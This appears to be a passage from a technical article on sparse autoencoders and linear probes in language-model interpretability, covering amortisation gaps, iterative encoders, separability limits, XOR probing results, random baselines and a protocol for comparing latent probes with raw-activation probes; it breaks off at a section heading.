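Take three concept vectors at 0°, 120° and 240° in a plane, each of length 1, with strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ between 0 and 1. If at most two concepts are active, the activation determines all three strengths, because each pair of vectors spans its own sector of the plane. The formula for $z_1$ depends on the sector:

$$z_1=x_1+0.58\,x_2\ \ \text{(with concept 2)},\qquad z_1=x_1-0.58\,x_2\ \ \text{(with concept 3)}$$

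When a ReLU latent fires, it applies a single linear formula to every activation. It can match one of these but not both.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general result of this kind. Sparse coding, the classical alternative to an SAE, infers the code for each sample separately. An SAE amortises this inference by learning one encoder and using it for all inputs. The amortisation gap is the difference between the best codes such an encoder can produce and the optimal ones. O'Neill and colleagues show that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity must have a non-zero gap if two or more concepts can be active at once and there are more concepts than dimensions, even where sparse optimisation could recover every code. This is because the latents' pre-activations vary in no more dimensions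 than the activation has, however many latents there are, and the nonlinearity cannot map them all to the optimal codes.

The theorem does not give the size of the gap. It also covers all possible sparse combinations, so an encoder might do well on the ones that occur in practice. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that closing the gap requires an encoder expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal sparse code for each activation.

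To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, with three concepts active at a time. They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average absolute correlation between each true concept's strength and that of the one latent matched to it. Perfect recovery scores 1. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard SAE encoder. When they supplied the true dictionary instead, per-sample optimisation scored highest.

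The ranking changed when the methods had to learn the dictionary themselves, with sparse coding scoring more than 10% above the rest. Computing an SAE's codes by per-sample optimisation on its own learned dictionary worked about as well as using an ordinary SAE. Better inference therefore helped very little with the SAE's dictionary, although it helped a great deal with a good one.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,896 directions on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they scored the interpretability of the latents using descriptions written by a language model. The median F1 was 0.83 with a hidden layer in the encoder and about 0.6 for both a standard SAE and sparse coding. They take this as evidence that interpretability does not require a simple encoder. However, they suspect that their sparse coding was poorly tuned, and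 they cannot yet explain why the hidden layer helps. The result does not resolve Bricken and colleagues' worry that a strong encoder finds features the model cannot access, since such features could still be interpretable.

### Encoders that take several steps

Per-sample optimisation corrects some false readings that a single encoder pass cannot. For example, the earlier "cat" and "happy" vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. An encoder that uses these dictionary directions as its weights gives a cat reading of 0.6 on a happy text that has nothing to do with cats. Different encoder weights would fix the error in this example, but not for every concept in superposition.

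Matching pursuit, an algorithm from the 1990s, deals with such overlaps by subtraction. It finds the dictionary direction with the largest inner product with the activation, records that product as the strength, subtracts the contribution, and repeats the procedure on the remainder. On the happy text it selects "happy" at strength 1, which leaves nothing, so the cat reading is 0. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built this algorithm into an SAE encoder, the MP-SAE, in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. The first selection is the Top-1 rule from the language example. Each later selection is linear in the remainder, but the remainder depends on the earlier selections, so it is a nonlinear function of the activation.

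Costa and colleagues designed the MP-SAE for hierarchies of concepts in which vectors at the same level may overlap but a parent and its child are perpendicular. On synthetic data with this structure, the MP-SAE preserved the relations both within and between levels, which the other SAEs they tested did not do.

Matching pursuit never revises a strength once it has set it. If the true strengths in a text are 1 for "happy" and 0.5 for "cat", it records 1.3 for "happy", because part of the cat signal counts towards "happy", and then only 0.32 for "cat". Other methods adjust all strengths together. FISTA, a fast algorithm for sparse optimisation, starts with every strength at zero. It repeatedly adjusts the strengths a little to reduce the reconstruction error, then moves them all towards zero, which removes the smallest. With a small sparsity penalty, it would end up close to 1 for "happy"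 and 0.5 for "cat".

Vompa proposes a middle course, the IHT-SAE. It starts from the code of an ordinary TopK encoder, adjusts all strengths according to the remaining error, keeps the $k$ largest and repeats. The number of steps does not depend on the number of active concepts, whereas matching pursuit needs at least one step for each. Vompa compared these encoders on CLIP, an image model, and Qwen3-4B, a language model, allowing 32 latents to fire. The loss columns give the increase in each model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

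| Encoder | CLIP, $R^2$ of reconstruction | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 steps | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 steps | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Iteration helped on CLIP whichever method Vompa used. On Qwen3-4B, 16 steps of the IHT-SAE added more loss than a single pass, while the MP-SAE cut the added loss by more than half. Vompa attributes this to a few very large strengths in the language model's activations, which matching pursuit removes first. All the encoders reached an $R^2$ of about 0.999 on Qwen3-4B, so the difference did not show up in reconstruction accuracy. Neither added loss nor $R^2$ measures whether concepts became easier to read.

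### New combinations of familiar concepts

An encoder or a probe can do well on the combinations of concepts in its training data and fail on others. In the earlier example of three vectors at 120°, suppose a linear probe is trained to detect whether $z_1$ exceeds 0.5. The training texts combine concept 1 with concept 2, or concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. The probe can learn the reading $x_1+0.58\,x_2$, which equals $z_1$ on texts that combine concepts 1 and 2, and $-z_3$ on texts that combine concepts 2 and 3. With a cut-off of 0.5, it makes no mistakes on the training texts. On a text that combines concepts 1 and 3, the same reading equals $z_1-z_3$. If the two strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the positive cases, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%.

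In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of failure on a larger scale. They drew concept strengths at random and mixed the concepts into fewer dimensions with a random matrix, so they knew the true dictionary. Whenever concept 1 was active, the other active concepts came from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. The task was again to detect whether concept 1 had a strength above 0.5.

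They compared three main approaches: a linear probe on the activation, a probe on the codes of several types of SAE, and a probe on codes from FISTA. FISTA used either the true dictionary (the "oracle") or one learned by alternating between inferring codes and updating directions. The oracle shows what is possible when the dictionary is known and only the codes must be inferred.

As the number of concepts grew from 50 to 10,000, with 10 active at a time, the oracle kept an accuracy of about 97% on new combinations, so the activations still contained what the task required. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report the oracle's MCC as at least 0.95 in their results but at least 0.83 in their conclusion. Both figures are far above those of the other methods at the largest sizes.

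With up to 500 concepts, FISTA with a learned dictionary reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, against 83% for the linear probe. With 10,000 concepts, its MCC dropped to about 0.3 and it fell behind the linear probe. Its MCC was nearly as high on new combinations as on familiar ones, so the drop came from difficulty learning the dictionary rather than from reliance on familiar combinations. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activation at any size.

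Linear probes can do well on a test of one label while recovering the full set of concepts poorly. With 10,000 concepts, the probes had an MCC below 0.1 across all the concepts, even though Barin-Pacela and colleagues had trained them on the true strengths. The probe for concept 1 still detected its label on new combinations with an AUC of about 0.93.

More data helped the learned dictionary but not the SAEs. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, going from 100 to 1,000 training samples raised the MCC of FISTA with a learned dictionary from about 0.5 to 0.98. The ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 with up to 100,000 samples, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

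That last result suggests that poor training explains part of the SAEs' failure. All the SAEs shared the same optimiser settings. In the smaller problems, the ReLU and JumpReLU versions activated about 90% of their latents when only about a tenth of the concepts were active, so their codes were hardly sparse, unlike Gemma Scope's. The experiment shows that SAEs can fail on a solvable problem, but it is weaker evidence that well-tuned SAEs must fail.

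### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

Since an SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together, either could cause the failure. To separate the two, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. If the encoder were the main problem, the codes should have improved sharply. They report that the MCC stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while FISTA with its own learned dictionary reached about 0.75 to 0.95.

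This is because the SAEs learned inaccurate dictionary directions. With 5,000 concepts, their average cosine with the true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35, so optimisation finds a sparse combination of the wrong directions. Consistent with this, when 10 concepts were active, the ReLU SAE fired about 120 latents, of which about one was correct. The alternating method did no better at this size, with a cosine of about 0.25, so learning a large dictionary is difficult for both approaches.

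Their results do not rule out the encoder as part of the problem. They write in the main text that replacing the encoder made no meaningful difference, but in an appendix they report consistent improvements, especially on new combinations. With 5,000 concepts and a better choice of sparsity penalty, replacing it raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs. With 100 concepts, the TopK SAE was an exception to the finding that the dictionaries were poor. Its directions had a cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on its dictionary reached an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations.

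The encoder itself can also cause failures on new combinations of concepts. In a toy problem with three concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer to an SAE's encoder. The encoder recovered the pairs from training almost perfectly, but it assigned every example of the new pair to one of those training pairs. The extra capacity reduced the amortisation gap only for combinations covered by the training data.

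Nobody knows the true dictionary for a language model, but researchers can still swap the encoder. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder of Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 9B with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit, and kept the number of active latents the same. The share of variance left unexplained fell by 3 to 5%, and the part of the error that could not be linearly predicted from the activation hardly changed. This agrees with the view that a better encoder alone gains little, although reconstruction only indirectly measures whether the directions match concepts.

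### Results on two language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran their methods on real activations from layer 4 of Pythia-70M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained logistic probes on eight text classification datasets, including biographies, product reviews, news articles and program code. The dictionaries had 2,048 directions for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the average accuracy on held-out texts.

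| Input to the probe | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA code, learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| SAE code | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Raw activation | 92.21% | 95.62% |

On Gemma 2 2B, the FISTA codes beat the SAE codes on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points. They beat the raw activation on six and lost on program code and Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. Per-sample inference is therefore practical with 16,384 directions and can produce codes that are easier to probe than those of the SAE in the comparison.

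The advantage over the raw activation is only 0.17 percentage points on both models. On Pythia-70M, with 1,000 test texts per dataset, that is about 14 texts out of 8,000. The reported uncertainties include variation between three training runs but not variation from the choice of test texts. The Pythia-70M dictionaries were also trained on just 50,000 tokens, compared with the 8 billion activations used by Bricken and colleagues, so the comparison is weak evidence about a fully trained SAE.

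The results also do not test the failure on unseen combinations of concepts that motivated the work. The training and test texts came from the same distribution, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. They suggest that weak inference explains why Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes did worse than raw probes when the test data differed from the training data. Checking this would require, for example, learning a dictionary without French legal texts, training a probe on French texts and legal texts but not on French legal texts, and then testing it on a model's activations for French legal texts.

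## Why linear separability alone shows little

A concept is linearly separable on a given set of texts if some hyperplane separates every activation with the concept from every activation without it. This gets easier as the activations have more dimensions, whatever the labels mean. An SAE can therefore make a concept separable just by expanding the activations from 2,304 dimensions to 16,384, even if none of its latents is related to the concept.

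### Separable and readable

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. In a plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A hyperplane can separate two finite sets without error exactly when their convex hulls share no points. The weak Catalan text in the earlier example could not be separated from the other three cases because it lay inside the triangle they formed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that the same condition determines whether a single ReLU latent can fire on every example of a concept and on nothing else in the dataset. They add that such a latent may also fire across large regions where the dataset has no points, so separating the data reveals little about concepts outside it.

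Linear readability concerns new examples, and linear separability neither implies it nor follows from it. If we label 1,000 texts by coin toss, a linear probe on 2,304 dimensions can normally separate them, but it will score about 50% on new texts. Conversely, a probe may identify French with 99% accuracy on new texts even though the concept is not separable, because one French text that consists mostly of English quotations lies among the English texts.

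### Cover's count

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a hyperplane can separate. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and consider hyperplanes through the origin. Assume that the points are in general position, which here means that any $d$ of them are linearly independent. Of the $2^N$ ways to label the points yes or no, the number that are separable is

$$C(N,d)=2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

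The formula follows from adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the first $N$ points stays separable for at least one label of the new point, and for both labels if a separating hyperplane can pass through that point. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension, so there are $C(N,d-1)$ labellings of this second kind, and $C(N+1,d)=C(N,d)+C(N,d-1)$. The binomial coefficients come from this recurrence, which is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle.

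If $N\le d$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and the count is $2^N$, so every labelling is separable. At $N=2d$, the sum includes half of the coefficients' total, so exactly half the labellings are separable. The separable share falls steeply around that point because it equals the probability of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2024) describes how physicists extended Cover's results and mathematicians later rigorously proved the threshold at two points per dimension.

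A probe's offset adds one dimension, so $d$ is 2,305 for an activation of Gemma 2 2B and 16,385 for the code of an SAE with 16,384 latents. The table gives the share of labellings that are separable if the points are in general position.

| Number of texts | Raw activation, 2,304 entries | Code, 16,384 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2,305 | all | all |
| 4,500 | 95% | all |
| 4,610 | 50% | all |
| 4,700 | 9% | all |
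| 5,000 | about 2 in 100 million | all |
| 32,770 | practically none | 50% |

Suppose an experimenter labels 5,000 texts by tossing a coin. A linear probe on SAE codes in general position can always separate the texts by label, even though a probe on the raw activations almost certainly cannot. Someone who looked only at separability would wrongly conclude that the SAE had revealed a concept.

Rare labels are easier still. Baldi and Vershynin (2021), in *A Theory of Capacity and Sparse Neural Encoding*, study random points of which a small share $q$ have the label 1. When there are many more points than dimensions, the limit of separability lies at

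$$2Nq\,\ln\frac{N}{d}=d$$

With ten points per dimension, this gives a share of about 2.2%. Among 23,040 activations of Gemma 2 2B, a random selection of 400 texts would therefore probably be separable from the rest, but a balanced random labelling of all 23,040 would not be. Separability is informative when the labels are balanced and there are far more than twice as many texts as dimensions, because random labels would then not be separable. Probing datasets are often much smaller than that.

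### Why the width of a sparse code overstates its dimension

The right-hand column of the table is an upper limit, because real SAE codes are not in general position. A latent that never fires on the dataset's texts cannot help a probe separate them, and two latents that always fire together in a fixed ratio help no more than one would. If only 3,000 of the 16,384 latents fire at least once across 5,000 texts, a probe has at most 3,001 useful parameters to fit (3,000 weights and a bias).

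Sparsity further limits what a probe can fit among similar texts. Texts that activate the same 50 latents have codes that differ only in those 50 entries, so a linear probe can fit every possible labeling of at most 51 such texts. In a ReLU SAE, a probe on these codes is also equivalent to a linear probe on the raw activations, so any gain over probing the raw activations comes from differences in which latents fire.

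Yet even 3,001 useful numbers could separate practically every labelling of 5,000 texts, since half of the labellings would still be separable with 6,002 texts. Rare latents make this worse. If a latent fires on only one text, a probe can use that latent's weight to set the text's label without affecting any other. Penalizing large weights limits this kind of fitting but does not prevent it.

### An extra latent and a meaningless label

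Let $a$ be 1 if a text is in French and $b$ be 1 if it is a legal text. Their exclusive or (XOR) is 1 if exactly one of them holds, as in French recipes and English contracts. With only $a$ and $b$ as coordinates, the four combinations are the corners of a square. The two corners where XOR is 1 lie on one diagonal, and the two where it is 0 lie on the other. The diagonals cross, so the convex hulls of the two classes meet and no line can separate them. Cover's formula with $d=3$ and $N=4$ gives 14 separable labellings out of 16, and the other two are XOR and its negation.

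An SAE could well learn another latent that fires on French legal texts, with value $ab$, because these texts have their own vocabulary. With this latent added, the weighted sum $a+b-2ab$ equals the XOR of $a$ and $b$.

| Text | $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | $a+b-2ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French recipe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| English contract | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| French contract | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

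All 16 labellings are now separable. If the three latents are accurate, the XOR label is also readable on new texts, so it would pass a test on held-out data. But this doesn't show that the network has a concept of "French or legal but not both", because the label became readable as a by-product of a latent for something else.

### XORs in a language model

Something similar happens in raw activations, as Sam Marks found in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that when two features are linearly readable in a language model's activations, their XOR often is too. Marks thought this so implausible that he ran experiments to refute it.

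He took 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and their 1,500 negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained logistic probes on layer 14 of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 entries, using 80% of the statements. One label was the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains a negation", a property with no apparent use to the model. The probes predicted this label almost perfectly on the remaining statements, and the same held for every other XOR he tried. This held-out accuracy is surprising. Perfect training accuracy would not have been, because a linear probe can generally fit any labels on 2,400 statements in 5,120 dimensions.

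To test whether such XORs arise by chance in any large network, Marks shuffled the weights within each parameter matrix, repeated the experiment and concluded that chance was not the explanation. One commenter objected that a shuffled network also lacks the general-purpose representations that could make XORs readable as a by-product. Another explained how this might happen. If the model represents "Alice" slightly differently when a negation is present, a probe can exploit the difference as long as it is systematic. A third commenter passed random vectors through ten untrained ReLU layers and found that XORs became readable, given some redundancy in the input. Marks leaned towards an explanation similar to the French contracts example above, in which many useful features each correlate a little with the conjunction of $a$ and $b$, and the probe adds them up.

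It is unclear how general the effect is. One commenter tried to replicate it on a different model with the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of an Amazon review. Probes scored over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR, no better than a probe for "$a$ or $b$", which agrees with XOR on three of the four combinations. Another reply showed that making the XOR of every subset of $m$ features separable takes about $2^{m/2}$ dimensions. This is impossible in 5,120 dimensions for 25 or more features, so a model can make only some of these XORs readable.

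### What held-out data rule out

Testing a linear probe on new examples rules out memorisation of individual training examples, which is the only way a probe can separate labels assigned by coin toss. The XOR results show that such testing does not rule out separability that is a by-product of other features. An ordinary random split also does not test new combinations of concepts.

A random split can also push a probe's held-out accuracy below chance. Some of Marks's probes scored below 50% on held-out statements, whereas a probe that had learned nothing should score about 50%. The statements were balanced overall, so if the training portion happened to contain too many true statements about India, the held-out portion contained too many false ones. A probe that learned "India means true" then did worse than guessing. Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs to check that a larger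 dataset removes the problem.

### Random control labels

Held-out examples often share words with the training examples, so a probe can also score well on them by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this on ELMo, an early language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can solve the control task on new sentences only by identifying each word and remembering its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

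| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising words. The same comparison can change conclusions about layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to access there.

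Many SAE latents fire on a single word or token, so a linear probe can memorise each word's tag by using these latents as a lookup table. If an SAE raises accuracy on a concept but raises accuracy on random tags even more, the improvement on the concept may come from easier memorisation.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges selectivity as a measure of the probe. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that random labels leave nothing in the activation for a probe to find. The activation carries the word's identity, and the random tag depends only on that identity, so a high control score may partly reflect what the activation contains and not just what the probe can learn.

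A control is only useful if it targets a shortcut the probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC on one model and 0.263 on another, so they detect more than position.

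### Description length

Two probes with the same final accuracy can differ greatly in how much data they needed to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, capture this by asking how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to compute the number. Online coding fits the probe to the labels sent so far, uses it to predict the next one and adds up the cost of each label:

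$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta_{t-1}$ is the probe's weights after training on the first $t-1$ labels. Variational coding instead adds the log loss on the data to a penalty for how far the weights have moved from a prior distribution.

Encoding 1,000 balanced binary labels takes 1,000 bits without a useful probe. If a probe guesses at random for the first 50 labels, then assigns 99% probability to its answers and is right 99% of the time, the first 50 labels take 50 bits and the other 950 take about 0.08 bits each, for a total of about 127 bits. If the probe reaches that level only after 800 labels, the total is about 816 bits. Random labels take about 1,000 bits or more, even if the probe eventually separates them all.

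Description length fits the original argument for SAEs, that concepts should become easier to learn from few labels. If a code has a latent for French, the labels should take fewer bits to encode than with the raw activation, even if both probes end up equally accurate. The measure identifies concepts that a probe can fit only with a lot of data. But it would not flag the XOR of "French" and "legal" in the example above, because a probe needs only three weights to read it and could learn them quickly.

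### Random dictionaries

None of these controls shows whether training the SAE made a difference. Testing that requires keeping the labels and replacing the dictionary, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first ran an experiment on synthetic data that cast doubt on the usual measures of SAE quality. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known directions, with 20 active on average, and trained SAEs with matching width and L0. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

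For real activations they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three partly random versions:

- The frozen decoder has random dictionary directions that never change, while its encoder trains normally.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions, while its thresholds and decoder train normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random dictionary directions and keeps each one at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

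The single-latent test fitted a probe to only the latent whose average value differed most between texts with and without a concept. The concepts included professions, languages and news topics, and guessing gives a score of 0.5. The causal editing test replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at making the intended change and at leaving other facts alone. The table shows results at an L0 of 160 for BatchTopK, a variant that selects the largest pre-activations across a batch of inputs.

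| SAE | Variance explained, layer 12 | Single latent, layer 12 | Single latent, layer 19 | Causal editing, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.806 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.722 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. The baselines score 0.69 on single-latent probing, compared with 0.72 for trained SAEs, and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72. They attribute the probing result to the number of latents, since some of tens of thousands will correlate with any concept by chance.

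Saying that the baselines match the trained SAEs overstates the result, because the two headline figures come from different baselines and no single baseline comes close on both. The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, even with only three training runs each. With JumpReLU SAEs at layer 19, the best baseline reached 0.736 on single latents, compared with 0.813 for the trained SAE.

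The baselines also differ in which parts are random. A probe on the code depends only on the encoder, which is fully trained in the frozen-decoder version, so the frozen encoder is the strictest baseline for readability. At layer 12 it scores 0.138 above guessing, compared with 0.221 for the trained SAE, so random encoder directions account for a little over 60% of the apparent success.

The soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal about real features, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of lining up with a given one. A random starting direction $u$ is nearly perpendicular to any feature direction $g$, so the vector $0.8u+0.6g$ satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature, far above the 0.02 typical of random directions. The soft-frozen SAE's success at causal editing is therefore weak evidence that random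 directions would suffice. However, tightening the constraint from 0.8 to 0.95 limits the cosine with the feature to about 0.3, and the causal editing score still fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, which supports Korznikov and colleagues' doubts about the test.

On the other layers, the causal editing test hardly distinguishes one SAE from another. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it never makes the intended change but always leaves other facts alone. At layer 19, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. Similar scores for trained and random SAEs are therefore weak evidence that the two are equally good.

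Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. A single-latent score of 0.72 needs a random baseline for comparison, because SAE training can explain only the difference between the two.

### Untrained language models

One can also train the SAE as usual but randomise the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before any training, and versions with weights redrawn at random. In a further control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the input had no consistent structure.

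One study scored 100 latents per SAE by how well a language model's description of each latent predicted the tokens on which the latent fired. In the largest model, the AUC curves for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. An interpretable latent therefore doesn't prove that the network learned the corresponding concept.

In random networks, however, the latents tended to fire on one token or a handful of tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers compute more abstract properties. A test that uses only concepts tied to single words could miss this difference.

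Heap and colleagues question their own random-network baseline because text is already sparse, with most words absent from any given sentence, and a random network may largely preserve that structure. If so, word-like latents that an SAE finds in the random network would reflect real structure in the text. The gap between trained and random networks also depends on the setting. It was wider in small Pythia models, Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in one-layer transformers, and other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

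### Does the readout carry over?

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode variables from recordings of many neurons. In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (2020), Bernardi, Benna and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys performing a task with eight conditions (four pictures in each of two contexts). Eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Bernardi and colleagues call the average decoding accuracy over all 35 splits the shattering dimensionality. It measures how many of these splits a linear readout can handle, and most of them have no particular meaning.

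Their second measure, cross-condition generalisation, trains a decoder on some of the conditions and tests it on the others. To decode context, for example, one could train on two of the pictures and test on the other two. This works only if the difference between contexts points in roughly the same direction whichever picture the monkey sees. They found that a brain area can score high on both measures, so a representation that supports many arbitrary labellings can still give some variables a consistent direction.

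The example of French and legal texts shows that a probe for a separable label can still fail on a new kind of text. With the coordinates $a$, $b$ and $ab$, both "French" and the XOR label are perfectly separable. Suppose we train a probe for each label on non-legal texts only, where the two labels coincide. Both probes learn to check whether $a$ exceeds 0.5. On legal texts, this rule is always right for French and always wrong for XOR.

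Marks worried that this would affect probes for ordinary concepts. If a probe for $a$ is trained only on examples where $b$ is 0, it cannot distinguish $a$ from the XOR of $a$ and $b$, and it may rely on both. If the model represented the two equally strongly, their contributions would cancel out when $b$ is 1, and accuracy would fall to 50%. In his data, the XORs were much weaker than the basic features. Negation dominated the first principal component of the activations and "Alice" the third, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on those beginning with "Bob:", but one trained on statements without a negation worked less well on negated ones.

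## Probes on latents compared with probes on raw activations

If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need fewer labels than a probe that weighs every entry of the raw activation. Since 2024, several groups have tested this by training both kinds of probe on the same labelled texts. Probes on raw activations usually perform better. The exceptions depend largely on how each probe combines the tokens of a text.

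### How to run the comparison

The basic protocol has six steps.

1. Collect texts with yes-or-no labels and divide them into training, validation and test texts.
2. Run the language model on every text and store its activations at one layer.
3. Reduce each text to one vector, either by taking a single token or by pooling (combining the vectors of all tokens, for example by averaging them).
4. Encode the activations with the SAE and use the training texts to select $k$ latents.
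5. Fit a logistic regression to the selected latents and choose its weight penalty on the validation texts.
6. Train a baseline on the raw activations, with the same texts, the same labels, the same access to tokens and as much tuning, and compare the two on the test texts.

The choice of layer can favour one kind of probe, because the layer where a few latents capture a concept may not be the one where a raw probe does best. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because their baselines did best there, which gives the baselines a slight advantage.

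To select latents for a dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues computed how much each latent's average value differs between the $n_1$ training texts with label 1 and the $n_0$ with label 0, and kept the $k$ latents with the largest difference:

$$\Delta_i=\left|\,\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{label 1}}f_i(x)-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{label 0}}f_i(x)\,\right|$$

Ranking latents by the difference in their mean activation between texts with and without the concept is quick, but it ignores how much each latent varies. Suppose the concept is French. Latent A fires at strength 2 on 60% of French texts and on nothing else, which gives a difference of 1.2 and an AUC of 0.8. Latent B averages 10 on French texts and 8.5 on others, with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. Its difference is 1.5, so it ranks above A, although its AUC is only about 0.58. The rule also scores each latent separately, so it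 can miss latents that are informative only in combination.

### A few latents or the whole code

A probe on $k$ latents can do worse than a raw probe because the SAE has discarded information the raw probe used, or because the SAE has spread that information over more than $k$ latents. Suppose a raw probe for French has an AUC of 0.95 and a probe on 16 latents has an AUC of 0.85. If a probe on all 16,384 latents reaches 0.94, the SAE has kept the information and 16 latents are too few. If the full probe reaches only 0.86 no matter how many labelled texts it is trained on, the SAE has probably lost the information or encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

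Kantamneni and colleagues expected a small number of latents to encode each concept, so their main experiments used 16 or 128 latents instead of the whole code. Their results are therefore evidence about whether a few latents suffice. In preliminary runs, the average test AUC rose with $k$ and with L0, while SAE width had little effect.

A probe with 16 weights is easy to fit, but it may not need fewer labels overall, because choosing the 16 latents uses labels too. With ten training texts, five of them French, a latent that fires on each text with probability one half, whatever the language, has a 1 in 512 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. Among 16,384 such latents, about 32 would do so by luck. Real latents mostly fire much more rarely, which lowers the number, but the selection step can still pick latents unrelated to French.

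### Four difficult conditions

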